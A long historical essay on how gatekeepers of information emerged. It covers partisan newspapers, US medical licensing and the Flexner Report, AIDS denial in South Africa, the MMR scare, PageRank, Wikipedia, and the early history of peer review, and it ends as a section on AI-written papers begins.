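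The code had little force. Frederick Bonfils, who ran the *Denver Post*, had attacked the Teapot Dome lease but stopped when one of the oilmen agreed to a payment. The society debated for years whether to expel him and never did. The schools and the code probably helped teach and spread habits that some papers already had. They cannot explain the rise of independent papers in the 1870s or most of the fall in charged language.

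### How long the change took

Hirano and Snyder found that party loyalty still shaped the news long after 1923. They searched newspapers for phrases such as "Republican convention" and "Democratic rally," along with partisan boasts and insults, and calculated what share of the pages with such phrases favored or covered the Republicans. They then compared Republican and Democratic papers in the same state to account for a dominant party making more news.

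The difference averaged 26 percentage points in 1884–1890 and 15 points in 1914–1920, and it did not reach zero until 1974–1980, so more of the decline came after 1920 than before. The study follows papers that lasted at least fifty years, so it shows changes at old party papers rather than their replacement by new ones. Population, wealth, the spread of radio and television, and local voting patterns each explain little of the decline. Population and wealth are only rough measures of the advertising market, so the economic explanation may still be right, but the evidence for it within individual papers is weak.

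Harsh language disappeared sooner. The difference in how often papers accused each party of corruption or waste had reached its lowest point by the 1930s. The remaining difference was mostly in how much attention papers gave each party, which is a milder fault than printing falsehoods. A Republican paper that covered more Republican meetings may have been giving its readers what they wanted.

The length of the transition gap therefore depends on the function. In 1835 competitors could correct a hoax within a week, although they could not make the *Sun* admit it. Restrained, factual reporting did not become normal until about the 1920s, some ninety years after Day's first issue, and balanced attention to the parties took about fifty years more. New Yorkers did not lose an existing protection during these periods, because the six-cent papers had never offered impartial news. Readers in 1900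 still lacked much of what later newspapers would provide, but they had more than readers in 1830.

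## The repeal of medical licensing in the United States

While penny newspapers were filling their columns with advertisements for pills and tonics, American states were repealing their medical licensing laws, which allowed only people approved by the state or its delegates to practice medicine. In 1825 sixteen states, about two thirds of the total, had such laws. Habinek and Haveman (2019) found in *Professionals and populists* that by the eve of the Civil War, doctors held licensing power only in New Jersey, North Carolina and the District of Columbia. North Carolina's board dated from 1859.

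### How the laws worked and how they ended

Most states that licensed doctors left the examining to medical societies run by a small elite of doctors. Unlicensed healers could usually still treat patients but could not sue those who refused to pay. Some states also imposed fines of $5 to $25, which were hard to collect. Licensing therefore certified some doctors but did little to keep anyone else from practicing.

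Some states' licensing boards collapsed for lack of members, including Illinois's in 1827 and Indiana's in 1830. Elsewhere, legislatures repealed the licensing laws, exempted rival healers from them or took away licensed doctors' privileges. New York dropped most of its penalties for unlicensed practice in 1844.

The sociologists Habinek and Haveman attribute the repeals to two movements. In states such as New York, rival healers built their own colleges and journals and lobbied against the licensing laws. In the South and on the frontier, according to their summary for the LSE, the main opponents were Andrew Jackson's Democrats, who attacked legal monopolies of every kind. Their statistical analysis of the repeals covers only twelve cases, so it cannot show how much each movement contributed.

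### Thomson's argument against doctors

The best-known rival was Samuel Thomson, a New Hampshire farmer with little schooling. He treated people with steam baths, cayenne pepper and lobelia, a native plant that causes vomiting. Thomson patented his system in 1813 and sold families the right to use it. Hundreds of thousands of Americans followed it, according to American Heritage.

In the preface to Thomson's *New Guide to Health*, an unnamed friend of his argued against the medical profession. The friend claimed that medical students memorized Latin names and learned "how much poison can be given without causing immediate death," then experimented on their patients until experience taught them to use fewer drugs. The friend also accused doctors of keeping medicine in a dead language so that ordinary people would not understand it, and of hounding competitors to protect their income. Patients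 could judge for themselves, the friend argued, whether a treatment had helped.

Thomson's followers were right that licensed doctors' drugs were dangerous. Doctors prescribed calomel, a mercury compound that could make a patient's teeth fall out, and they also drained blood and raised blisters. George Washington's doctors gave him calomel and drained about half his blood on the day he died, according to the New England Historical Society. In Paris, Pierre Louis had compared patients bled early in their illness with patients bled later, and found that bleeding did much less good than the profession believed. American doctors who knew this work often preferred to let the body heal itself.

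The claim that patients could judge treatments for themselves was weaker. Most people recover from most illnesses, so a patient who felt better after taking the herb lobelia could not tell whether it had helped. Doctors who bled their patients also mistakenly credited the treatment when patients recovered.

Thomson had rejected the doctors' certification, but he also needed a way to control quality and had begun to issue his own. The book warns that some people were selling poisonous drugs under his name, and that any treatment that departed from its directions was unauthorized.

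Thomson's own treatment could be deadly. In January 1809 he went to see Ezra Lovett, a young man in Beverly, Massachusetts, who had been at home with a cold. Over about a week he sweated Lovett and gave him repeated doses of lobelia. When the drug no longer made Lovett vomit, Thomson gave him more, and Lovett went into convulsions and died. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court tried Thomson for murder in *Commonwealth v. Thompson*. The judges had little doubt that the treatment had killed Lovett, but they held that no law stopped an honest man, however ignorant, from prescribing for a willing patient. They added that a jury could have convicted Thomson of manslaughter if he had known that lobelia had already harmed others. The prosecutor said that several earlier patients had died, but the only one of his witnesses to appear on this point testified that Thomson had cured him, and Thomson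 went free.

Lovett died long before the repeals, in a state whose medical society already examined doctors. Repeal therefore changed less in practice than one would expect from the number of states that repealed their licensing laws.

### Rival schools, for-profit colleges and patent medicines

Thomson distrusted formal schooling, but some of his followers broke with him and opened colleges. The most successful were the eclectics, who combined his herbs with remedies from other traditions. Homeopaths, whose system came from Germany, gave drugs that caused symptoms like those of the disease. The doses were so small that the patient often drank little but water. By 1860 these and other rivals had about seventeen colleges, while regular doctors, dentists and pharmacists had more than fifty.

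Habinek and Haveman estimate that rival groups ran 3.75 times as many colleges in a state after it repealed licensing as they had under licensing. When they account for population, economic growth and other colleges, the ratio falls to a little under two. Much of the growth would probably have happened without repeal.

For-profit medical colleges had appeared early in the century, before most of the repeals. No authority could stop a group of doctors from opening one, and professors who lost a quarrel with their colleagues often founded a rival school. Some did little more than sell diplomas, while others taught much the same courses as the older colleges. Harvard's medical school ran for profit from 1810 until the 1870s. By 1860 the country had more than 55,000 doctors, probably the most per head in the world. Even on the frontier, as many as two thirds of practitioners had a degree, but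 patients could no longer judge much about a doctor from it.

Many people bought patent medicines instead of seeing a doctor. These were ready-made remedies that seldom had a patent. Makers sold them through traveling shows, by mail and mainly through newspaper advertisements. Many contained alcohol or opium that the makers did not list on the label. Mothers gave teething babies Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, which contained morphine.

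### What is known about injuries and deaths

No reliable figures exist for deaths caused by unlicensed healers, licensed doctors or patent medicines in these decades. The Census Bureau began publishing annual death statistics only in 1900, at first for ten states, so nobody can compare national death rates before and after the repeals.

Trials show that some patients died. In 1837, New York prosecuted a Thomsonian named R. K. Frost after a patient's death. But trials are not enough to establish a death rate, and they are a poor guide to which kind of healer was more dangerous. The reasoning of the Massachusetts judges applied to licensed doctors too, so a doctor who bled a patient to death while honestly trying to cure him had committed no crime.

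Homeopaths collected statistics in which their patients died less often than those of regular doctors. The homeopaths' patients may have been richer or less ill, but the result is plausible, since the water homeopaths gave was safer than the mercury regular doctors prescribed. Competition probably also improved regular medicine. Hamowy writes in *The Early Development of Medical Licensing Laws in the United States, 1875-1900* that by the 1870s the rivals' success had led regular doctors to bleed less and prescribe fewer metallic drugs. Hamowy was sympathetic to the open market and was writing in a libertarian journal, but Habinek and Haveman are just as critical of the older treatments.

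### The return of licensing

Regular doctors founded the American Medical Association in 1847. The association wanted fewer and better-educated doctors, partly for financial reasons. Hamowy quotes a professor who predicted that higher standards would bring "fewer doctors and larger profits for the diminished number."

Texas and California set up examining boards in 1876, and Illinois and Alabama passed strong laws the next year. The Illinois board estimated that within a year it had driven out at least 1,400 practitioners without degrees, though it had reason to exaggerate. By 1890 twenty-eight states and territories had weaker laws that only required doctors to register, usually with a diploma. These laws were easy to evade. In Ohio, for example, courts assumed that an accused person had a diploma, and prosecutors could not prove otherwise.

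Regular doctors could not get strong licensing laws without help from the homeopaths and eclectics, whom they wanted to eliminate. Some states put these rivals on the examining boards, and others gave them boards of their own. Texas let its examiners test candidates on anatomy but forbade questions about treatments, so the state took no position on how to cure patients.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled such laws constitutional in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). The state had convicted Frank Dent, an eclectic, of practicing without a license because its board of health did not consider his college reputable. The justices reasoned that a state may demand skill and learning from people on whom the public must rely. Laws modeled on West Virginia's eventually turned medicine into a state-controlled profession, according to the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, which presents the work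 of the historian James Mohr. State legislatures passed more than 400 laws on medical practice between 1875 and 1915, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Promoting a More Adaptable Physician Pipeline*.

These laws did not cover patent medicines. In October 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams began a series in *Collier's* magazine called "The Great American Fraud." He reported what popular remedies contained and named people who had died after taking headache powders. A companion article revealed that many newspaper advertising contracts let a medicine maker cancel if the state passed a law against its products, which gave the newspapers that signed them a financial reason to oppose regulation.

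Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in June 1906. Labels had to disclose alcohol, opiates, cocaine and several other drugs, and could not contain false statements. Makers could still sell drugs without testing them, and the act did not apply to newspaper advertisements. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false statements covered a product's ingredients but not its power to cure. In 1912 Congress banned false claims of a cure, but only where prosecutors could prove intent to defraud.

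### Midwife licensing and deaths in childbirth

The best evidence that licensing saved lives concerns midwives, who attended about half of American births in 1900. Most births took place at home with one attendant, so a death was easier to connect to the quality of care than it would be in a modern hospital. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used the fact that 22 states began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Their basic equation is

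ln(maternal deaths per 100,000 births) = *β* × (license required) + state effect + year effect + other factors.

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The coefficient *β* then shows whether deaths fell more in states that introduced licensing than in states that did not. The other factors include the number of doctors and deaths from typhoid, a sign of dirty water. The table converts the main results into percentages.

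| Outcome | Change after licensing |
|---|---|
| All maternal deaths | −7% to −8% |
| All maternal deaths, states with the easiest requirements | −5% |
| Deaths from childbed fever | −8% |
| Maternal deaths from other causes | −7% |
| Maternal deaths in towns over 10,000 | −9% |
| Maternal deaths elsewhere | −4%, not statistically clear |
| Deaths from sepsis unrelated to childbirth | no clear change |
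| Deaths from tetanus | no clear change |

Childbed fever is an infection that attendants often spread with unwashed hands. If a general improvement in hygiene had caused the fall in deaths, sepsis and tetanus deaths should have fallen too. Before the laws took effect, maternal deaths were not falling faster in the states that passed licensing laws than in other states. The effect was strongest in towns, where officials enforced the laws more strictly. If midwives attended 40% of births and the laws affected only those births, deaths among their patients fell by about 18%.

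In the states with the easiest requirements, a midwife could get a license after basic instruction from a nurse or health officer. Deaths still fell there, so teaching may have mattered as much as excluding incompetent midwives. The effect was larger in states with large Black populations, but separate estimates for white and nonwhite mothers, which begin only in 1910, are too imprecise to show which group benefited more.

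Doctors had campaigned for these laws by blaming midwives for childbed fever. Yet several studies at the time found that mothers died more often with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Doctors may have seen harder cases, but they also overused forceps and carried infections from other patients.

The evidence on licensing doctors is more limited. According to Anderson and colleagues, an earlier study by Law and Kim linked stricter rules for doctors to fewer deaths in childbirth, but it had data for only two years, 1920 and 1930.

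### The Flexner Report and the Black medical schools

In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a Carnegie Foundation survey of every medical school in the United States and Canada, and condemned most of them. Schmick (2022), in *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution*, notes that Flexner recommended closing all but 28 American schools, and that the number of American schools fell by 40% through closures and mergers between 1905 and 1915. Many had closed before the report came out, as states and the American Medical Association raised standards.

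In *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared counties by how close they were to closing schools, how many graduates those schools had produced and when they closed. Nearby closures reduced the number of doctors per head by 4%. Infant mortality nevertheless fell by 8% and other mortality by 4%, which suggests that badly trained doctors had been doing more harm than good. Cleaner water and milk were also saving lives in those years, so the result depends on those improvements not having been greater near the closures.

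Patients seem to have made little use of Flexner's findings when they chose a doctor. Andrews (2022) concludes in *Reporting versus Reputation* that doctors' existing reputations reduced the effect of Flexner's judgments of their schools. The reforms probably worked mainly by preventing weak schools from training more doctors.

Black Americans bore much of the harm from these reforms. Seven medical schools for Black students were open in 1910, and Flexner wrote that five of them were "in no position to make any contribution of value" (quoted in *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors*). By 1924 only Howard and Meharry remained. White schools in the South did not admit Black students, so Black applicants had few alternatives. The Marshall Project's *The Black Mortality Gap and a Century Old Document* (2021) argues that the reformers imposed exacting standards without giving Black schools the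 means to meet them.

Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* that the five lost schools would have produced between 27,773 and 35,315 more graduates by 2019. This estimate assumes that each school would have grown to 100 graduates a year, but they had averaged between three and eleven. At those rates, the five together would have produced about 3,100 graduates over the same period, so roughly nine tenths of the estimate comes from the assumed growth. Enrollment at Black schools had also begun to fall by 1906, after medical colleges started to require a high school diploma.

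The loss was still serious. Schools that later closed had trained 29% of the Black doctors practicing in the South in 1906, according to The Conversation's *Only 1.6% of US doctors were Black in 1906*. *The Disappearance of Black Men From Medicine* (Webb-Detiege, 2024) reports that Black men made up 2.7% of American doctors in 1940 and 2.6% in 2018. Clay and colleagues found that average mortality fell, but Black patients may still have been harmed, since many white doctors and hospitals turned them away.

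Rural areas also lost doctors. Longer training cost more, which kept out poor and rural students, who were the most likely to practice in the countryside. Carolyn Moehling and colleagues, quoted in National History Day's *The Consequences of Reform*, suggest that today's shortage of rural doctors may have begun with these reforms.

### Why control returned when it did

Doctors wanted less competition as much in 1847 as in 1877, but for those thirty years they persuaded few legislatures to help them. From the late 1860s they began to produce results that outsiders could see and that homeopaths and eclectics could not match. Surgeons adopted antiseptic methods after 1867, and more of their patients survived. Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882. In 1894 Émile Roux reported that about a quarter of the children with diphtheria who received a new antitoxin at a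 Paris hospital had died, compared with about half before its use.

Some governments licensed doctors without proof that medicine worked. European governments imposed strict training rules and penalties in the early nineteenth century, when their doctors, like American doctors, were bleeding patients. American doctors had to win over voters who distrusted monopolies, so evidence probably mattered more in the United States. But the first new state laws came before most of the new treatments, and they were weak or avoided the question of treatment. State governments were also becoming stronger in these years, so it is difficult to say how much of the change was due to better medicine.

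Better medicine changed what a licensing board could enforce. In 1825 an examiner would have asked a candidate when to bleed a patient and how much calomel to give. In 1915 a midwife's license could require her to wash her hands and call a doctor when a birth went wrong, and both rules prevented deaths.

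## The early web: AIDS denial in South Africa and the rise of Wikipedia

American doctors regained control of medicine partly because they had begun to offer treatments that worked. Effective AIDS drugs existed in 1999, but South African President Thabo Mbeki's government kept them out of the public health service. Mbeki told legislators to read about the drugs' dangers on the internet. The deaths that followed are the most serious harm attributed to the early web. The web had opened to the public in 1991 and let people publish worldwide without an editor's approval.

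### What AIDS denial claimed

AIDS is a collapse of the immune system caused by a virus, HIV. A 1987 journal article by Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, started the movement to deny this. According to *HIV Denial in the Internet Era* (Smith and Novella, 2007), most denialists came to believe that HIV was harmless, and some that it did not exist. They blamed AIDS in rich countries on recreational drugs and AIDS in Africa on malnutrition and poor sanitation. They also claimed that AZT, the first drug used against HIV, caused AIDS.

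Researchers had already answered these claims when Mbeki encountered them. In 1995 the journal *Science* investigated Duesberg's main arguments and found that none held up, according to Nattrass's *AIDS, Science and Governance* (2006). American deaths from AIDS then fell by about 40% between 1995 and 1997 as doctors began to combine AZT with newer drugs, which could hardly have happened if the drugs were causing AIDS. Giving AZT to pregnant women cut the transmission of HIV to their babies by about two thirds. The drug had side effects, but trials had measured them and the benefits were much larger. Denialists had argued in the 1980s that drugs did not prolong patients' lives. Smith and Novella write that when the new combinations did, denialists stopped accepting survival as evidence.

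### How Mbeki met the denialists

The South African government had turned against AZT before Mbeki read any of this. In October 1998, when he was deputy president, the health ministry stopped pilot projects that gave the drug to pregnant women. The minister, Nkosazana Zuma, said even short courses cost too much, according to The New York Review of Books. Politicsweb's *Here is the evidence of Mbeki's denialism* says Mbeki was introduced to the denialists in 1999.

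That introduction seems to have come through a newspaper. In March 1999 *The Citizen* printed "AZT: A medicine from hell" by Anthony Brink, a lawyer with no medical training. Two weeks later it printed a reply from the head of a society of AIDS doctors. Nattrass reports that the promoters of a rival drug, Virodene, brought the exchange to Mbeki's attention. According to Gumede, in *Mbeki's AIDS denial*, Brink gave Mbeki a copy of his book on AZT in July. Mbeki then searched online and came across Virusmyth, a website that collected denialist writing.

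On October 28, 1999, Mbeki, by then president, told the upper house of parliament that a "large volume of scientific literature" alleged that AZT was dangerous. In the speech, *Address of President Mbeki, at the National Council of Provinces*, he urged members to read this literature on the internet so that they would all share "the same base of information." According to JournAIDS's *AZT Toxicity*, one of his press officers confirmed that he had a thick set of documents from many websites, including the World Health Organization's.

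Mbeki used the web, but nobody has established how much of his reading he found there and how much Brink and others gave him. Weinel (2009), in *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*, thinks this hardly matters, because the mistake was relying on reading alone. An outsider can often follow what a scientific paper claims, but it is much harder to know whether specialists believe it, because they settle that largely in conversation, at conferences and through their knowledge of one another's work. Mbeki therefore had the documents without the certification that other gatekeepers provided. A website that placed discredited papers beside sound ones did not show which ones specialists believed.

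Mbeki could have consulted South Africa's internationally respected AIDS researchers. Malegapuru Makgoba, an immunologist who headed the state's Medical Research Council, and the zoologist Michael Cherry both sent him detailed rebuttals early in 2000. Cherry pointed out that a paper Mbeki had sent him ignored the best evidence and never weighed AZT's side effects against the infections it prevented. Mbeki forwarded the criticism to the paper's lead author and sent her answer back to Cherry. Nattrass observes that a reader without medical training could make little sense of such an exchange, since each side cited studies and accused the other of misreading them.

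### What the government did about the drugs

In May 2000 Mbeki convened a panel to debate the cause of AIDS. About half of its 33 members were denialists. A South African scientist told Weinel that the panel included nearly all the denialists there were, but only a small sample of the world's AIDS researchers. That July some 5,000 scientists signed the Durban Declaration, which called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous" (quoted in JournAIDS's *Durban Declaration*). Mbeki's spokesman said the declaration would end up in the office dustbin.

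The panel's disagreement gave the new health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, a reason to ask for more research. She rejected two reports in which the Medicines Control Council, the country's drug regulator, had concluded that AZT's benefits outweighed its risks. The government also restricted the use of nevirapine, a cheaper drug that could protect a baby with one dose each for mother and child, although the manufacturer had offered it free for five years. In 2002 the government obstructed a $72 million grant to KwaZulu-Natal province from the Global Fund, an international health fund.

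Activists sued, and the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide nevirapine to pregnant women. In March 2003 the activists began a campaign of civil disobedience, which they suspended in April after the deputy president asked for more time. In August, days after they had threatened to resume the campaign and months before an election, the cabinet agreed to treat AIDS patients in public clinics. By December 2005 the public program was treating 111,786 people, less than 29% of its target.

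### The estimate of 330,000 lives lost

Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared what the government did with what they thought it could have done. Antiretrovirals are drugs that act against HIV. For each year the researchers calculated

lives lost = AIDS deaths × (share who could have been treated − share treated).

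The death figures came from UNAIDS, the United Nations program on AIDS. The share of people who could have been treated was a judgment based on falling drug prices and rising foreign aid.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Treated | Could have been treated | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
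| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | 334,300 |

The calculation assumed that treatment added 6.7 years of life on average, so a "life lost" here means a death that came years too early. A similar calculation for babies assumed 60,000 infections a year and a drug that prevented 47% of them, which gave about 35,000 avoidable infections. Together, the early deaths and infant infections amounted to at least 3.8 million lost years of life.

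The assumption that treatment could have reached 50% of patients by 2005 looks modest, since neighboring Botswana and Namibia reached 85% and 71%. If the assumed maximum is lowered to 40%, the estimate falls to 226,800 deaths, and if it is raised to 70%, the estimate rises to 503,300.

The number of deaths is more doubtful. *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends* (Johnson, May and colleagues, 2017) fitted a model to South Africa's death records, which most earlier models had not used, and found that adult HIV deaths peaked at 231,000 in 2006. The UNAIDS figures include children, but even allowing for that, they look too high. If the true number of deaths was a quarter lower than the UNAIDS figure in every year, Chigwedere and colleagues' method would give about 250,000 lives lost. Johnson and colleagues also found that most adults who died of HIV before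 2005 had never been diagnosed, so treating half of all patients would have required a lot of testing as well as drugs.

Another estimate is based on what one province did rather than on a guess about what was feasible. The Western Cape, one of South Africa's nine provinces, defied national policy and supplied the drugs. Nattrass (2008), in *AIDS and the scientific governance of medicine in post-apartheid South Africa*, calculated that if the whole country had matched it, 343,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2007 and 171,000 fewer would have caught HIV. The Western Cape was richer than most provinces and had better hospitals, so others might not have been able to match it. Even so, hundreds of thousands of people very probably died years earlier because of the delay.

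### How much the web contributed

Denialist websites were as easy to reach from Botswana as from South Africa, yet Botswana's president began a national treatment program while Mbeki was questioning whether HIV caused AIDS. The web therefore cannot explain why the two countries' policies differed. Few South Africans were online in 2000, and most patients could not get the drugs because the government would not supply them. The harm did not depend on patients reading Virusmyth and refusing treatment.

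The Medicines Control Council, the country's drug regulator, also held firm where it had the power to do so. It could keep a bad drug off the market, though it had no power to make the health minister buy an effective one. In 1997 the promoters of Virodene, which was made from an industrial solvent, presented patients to the cabinet and received a standing ovation. The council refused to allow trials on patients, and kept refusing after the government replaced its chairman.

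Politicsweb's *The Virodene affair (V)* argues that Virodene explains much of the resistance to AZT, since senior figures in the ruling party were secretly helping to fund the rival drug. The ministry stopped the AZT pilots a month after the first Virodene trial began in London. The cabinet changed course in April 2002, weeks after a trial on Tanzanian volunteers showed that Virodene had no effect on HIV. The timing suggests a link, but courts and party members were also pressing the government to change its policy that spring. Cost also mattered. Gumede reports that the finance minister called claims for the drugs "a lot of voodoo" and thought buying them would waste money.

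Established journals had given AIDS denial its scientific standing. *Cancer Research* published Duesberg's 1987 article. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published another in 1989, setting off a dispute over peer review that Liversidge described in *PNAS Publication Of AIDS Article Spurs Debate Over Peer Review*. In 1998 *Genetica* printed a summary of the denialists' case, followed in the same issue by a point-by-point refutation. Duesberg's biographer, himself a denialist, says the summary made a major impression on Mbeki.

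The web gathered this material and made it easy to find. One denialist group credited "the ascendance of the internet" with reviving its campaign, and the web probably helped Mbeki find allies abroad. Mbeki also gave Virusmyth a standing that internet searches could not have given it. *Mbeki's AIDS torch shines on in cyberspace* (Underhill, 2002) reports that by August 2002 the site was displaying his name and photograph on a petition. The web plausibly hardened his views and supplied him with arguments, but his government bears most of the responsibility for the deaths, because it had begun withholding the drugs for other reasons and had the power to continue.

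### The MMR scare

In the same years, Britain had a medical scare in which the web at first played little part. In February 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues about twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, mostly autism. In eight cases, parents or a doctor linked the first symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved a connection. But at a press conference, Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

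Newspapers and broadcasters carried the claim to the public. Coverage peaked around the start of 2002, after Prime Minister Tony Blair declined to say whether his baby son had received the vaccine. Reporters often set Wakefield against a health official as though the evidence were evenly balanced. A Cardiff University survey found that about half the public believed it was. That November, a Danish study of more than 500,000 children found no link between the vaccine and autism.

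In England, the share of two-year-olds vaccinated with MMR fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. It took another ten years to rise back to about 93%. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. In 2006, a 13-year-old boy became the first person in Britain to die of acute measles in 14 years.

The correction also came from a newspaper. In February 2004 Brian Deer reported in the *Sunday Times* that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine makers had funded Wakefield's research. Within weeks, ten of his co-authors withdrew the suggestion of a link, and vaccination rates soon began to recover. *The Lancet* did not retract the paper until 2010, after Britain's medical regulator found Wakefield guilty of dishonesty.

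Only about one British household in ten had internet access when the paper appeared. By 2002 nearly half did, so websites may have helped to keep the scare going, but by then the claim had already passed peer review and the national press had spread it. The damage was also far smaller than in South Africa. British officials kept recommending the vaccine and supplying it free, and at the worst point four families in five still accepted it.

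### Search ranking by links

When Mbeki was reading about AZT, most search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them, so a site could climb by repeating a popular term. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, two Stanford students, had proposed another method in 1998 and founded Google to use it. They treated a link as a vote, and gave more weight to votes from pages that had themselves attracted many links. A page's score, *R*, was

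*R* = (1 − *d*) + *d* × (*R*₁/*L*₁ + *R*₂/*L*₂ + …),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the scores of the pages that link to it and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the numbers of links on those pages. Brin and Page usually set *d* at 0.85.

A page with no incoming links scores 0.15. If a health agency's page scores 10 and links to five others, each of them gains 0.85 × 10/5, or 1.7. A link from a page with no incoming links and no other outgoing links adds 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, so the agency's link adds about thirteen times as much. Sites that link only to one another can raise their average score from 0.15 to 1, but only links from outside can raise it further.

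Search ranking became a new kind of gatekeeper. A page at the bottom of the results stayed online for anyone who had its address, but hardly anyone saw it. Readers also treated a high position as a sign of quality. *In Google We Trust* (2007), a study by Bing Pan and colleagues at Cornell, found that students still tended to choose the pages near the top when the researchers secretly reversed the order of Google's first ten results.

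A link shows that somebody found a page worth pointing to, not that the page is true. In 2004 Google's first result for the word "Jew" was an antisemitic website. Google declined to remove it by hand and posted an explanation instead. Bloggers then organized a campaign of links to the word's entry in Wikipedia, a three-year-old encyclopedia, which lifted the entry above the website.

### Wikipedia's rules and its failures

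In 2000 the entrepreneur Jimmy Wales and the philosopher Larry Sanger started Nupedia, an encyclopedia whose articles went through seven stages of expert review. It approved about two dozen articles before it closed in 2003. Wales and Sanger launched Wikipedia in January 2001 to supply Nupedia with drafts. Anyone could write and edit articles on Wikipedia without approval, and it had nearly 20,000 within a year.

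Wikipedia did almost no screening, so it depended on correction. The software saved every version of an article, along with the editor's user name or internet address, so undoing damage took less effort than causing it. Volunteers watched a running list of new changes, and editors could ask to be notified when a particular article changed. Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave studied these histories in 2004. They found that when somebody deleted most of an article, half of the repairs came within about three minutes. The average repair time was more than a week because a few deletions went unnoticed for a very long time.

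Wikipedia developed its rules on content over its first few years. Editors had to write from a neutral point of view, cite published sources for anything that others might challenge, and leave out original research. They also had to give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. Under that rule, an article on the cause of AIDS could not give denialists the equal weight they had on Mbeki's panel, where they held half the seats.

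The system failed badly in 2005. On May 26 Brian Chase, who worked for a delivery company in Nashville, posted a false Wikipedia biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor and former aide to Robert Kennedy. It claimed that Seigenthaler had briefly been a suspect in the murders of John and Robert Kennedy. Three days later a volunteer corrected the spelling of the word "early" and left the rest alone. The accusation stayed up for 132 days, and other websites copied it. Chase confessed after a critic of Wikipedia traced his internet address, and said he had meant it as a joke on a colleague.

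Seigenthaler complained in *USA Today* that he had nobody to sue, because American law does not hold a website liable for what its users write. England's system after 1695 had depended on the courts being able to find a printer or author. Wikipedia responded with more screening. From December 2005, only registered users could create articles on the English Wikipedia, administrators could stop newcomers from editing pages that were being vandalized, and a new policy required editors to remove unsourced, damaging claims about living people immediately.

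That same month, *Nature* published a comparison of Wikipedia with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Its reporters sent pairs of science articles to specialists without saying which encyclopedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in *Britannica*, about three per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

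*Britannica* called the study fatally flawed and demanded a retraction. It objected that *Nature* had sent some reviewers only extracts and then counted the missing material as omissions, had taken other texts from a yearbook and a children's edition, and had not checked the reviewers' criticisms. *Nature* stood by the result and replied that any mistakes by the reviewers would have affected both encyclopedias, since the reviewers did not know which was which. That reply does not answer the objection about extracts. Science was also one of Wikipedia's better subjects, and a comparison of biographies might well have gone worse for it. The study is decent evidence only that volunteers could come close to a professional encyclopedia on scientific topics.

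### Why this gap was shorter than the newspapers'

The first popular web browser appeared in 1993. By 2006, thirteen years later, Google was ranking pages for hundreds of millions of people, and Wikipedia had most of the rules it uses today. By comparison, American newspapers took about ninety years to make restrained, factual reporting normal.

Part of the difference is that errors and rules were easier to change on the web. A false story in the *Sun* stayed in every copy already sold, while a Wikipedia editor could correct the only copy that most readers saw. Wikipedia's volunteers could change a rule after arguing about it among themselves, and Google could adjust its formula for everyone at once. Google also had a commercial reason to put useful pages first, because doing so brought it users and, later, advertising, whereas a party editor in 1872 could lose political favors by printing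 a scandal.

The successors also had less to build than the penny editors, who had to develop reporting almost from nothing. Google counted links that universities, newspapers and government agencies had already made, and Wikipedia told its editors to cite journals and the press. Alvin Goldman had argued that bloggers likewise relied on reporting that newspapers paid for. Wikipedia now competes with AI answers and with the AI-written Grokipedia, but it still relies on others to find things out. Its rules would have allowed the MMR claim in 1998, with a citation to *The Lancet*.

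HIV denial later declined. Smith (2024), in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, attributes the decline to growing evidence, estimates of the death toll in South Africa, and publicity about a prominent American denialist whose young daughter had died. Denial has since revived along with distrust of medicine, even though anyone with a phone can find the correct account in seconds.

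## Peer review and preprint servers under AI-written papers

Wikipedia could tell its editors to cite scientific journals because specialists had usually checked the research before a journal printed it. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, but peer review, in which journals send papers to outside referees, became the general rule only in the later twentieth century.

### How outside refereeing became standard

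Early editors mostly judged submissions themselves. *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit et al., 2026) says that some began to consult specialists in the nineteenth century because they recognized the limits of their own knowledge. The historian Aileen Fyfe and her colleagues have shown that the Royal Society of London was collecting written reports on papers by the 1830s, but many journals managed without them. In 1936 the *Physical Review* sent one of Albert Einstein's papers to a referee, who found a real mistake. Einstein withdrew the paper and complained that he had not authorized the editor to show it to specialists before printing. *Nature* published James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA without refereeing, and made outside review a general requirement only in 1973.

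The historian Melinda Baldwin traces the belief that science depends on peer review to the United States in the 1970s. Members of Congress were attacking how government agencies awarded research grants, and scientists defended the judgment of their peers. Peer review had therefore been the general standard for only about fifty years when AI-written papers appeared.

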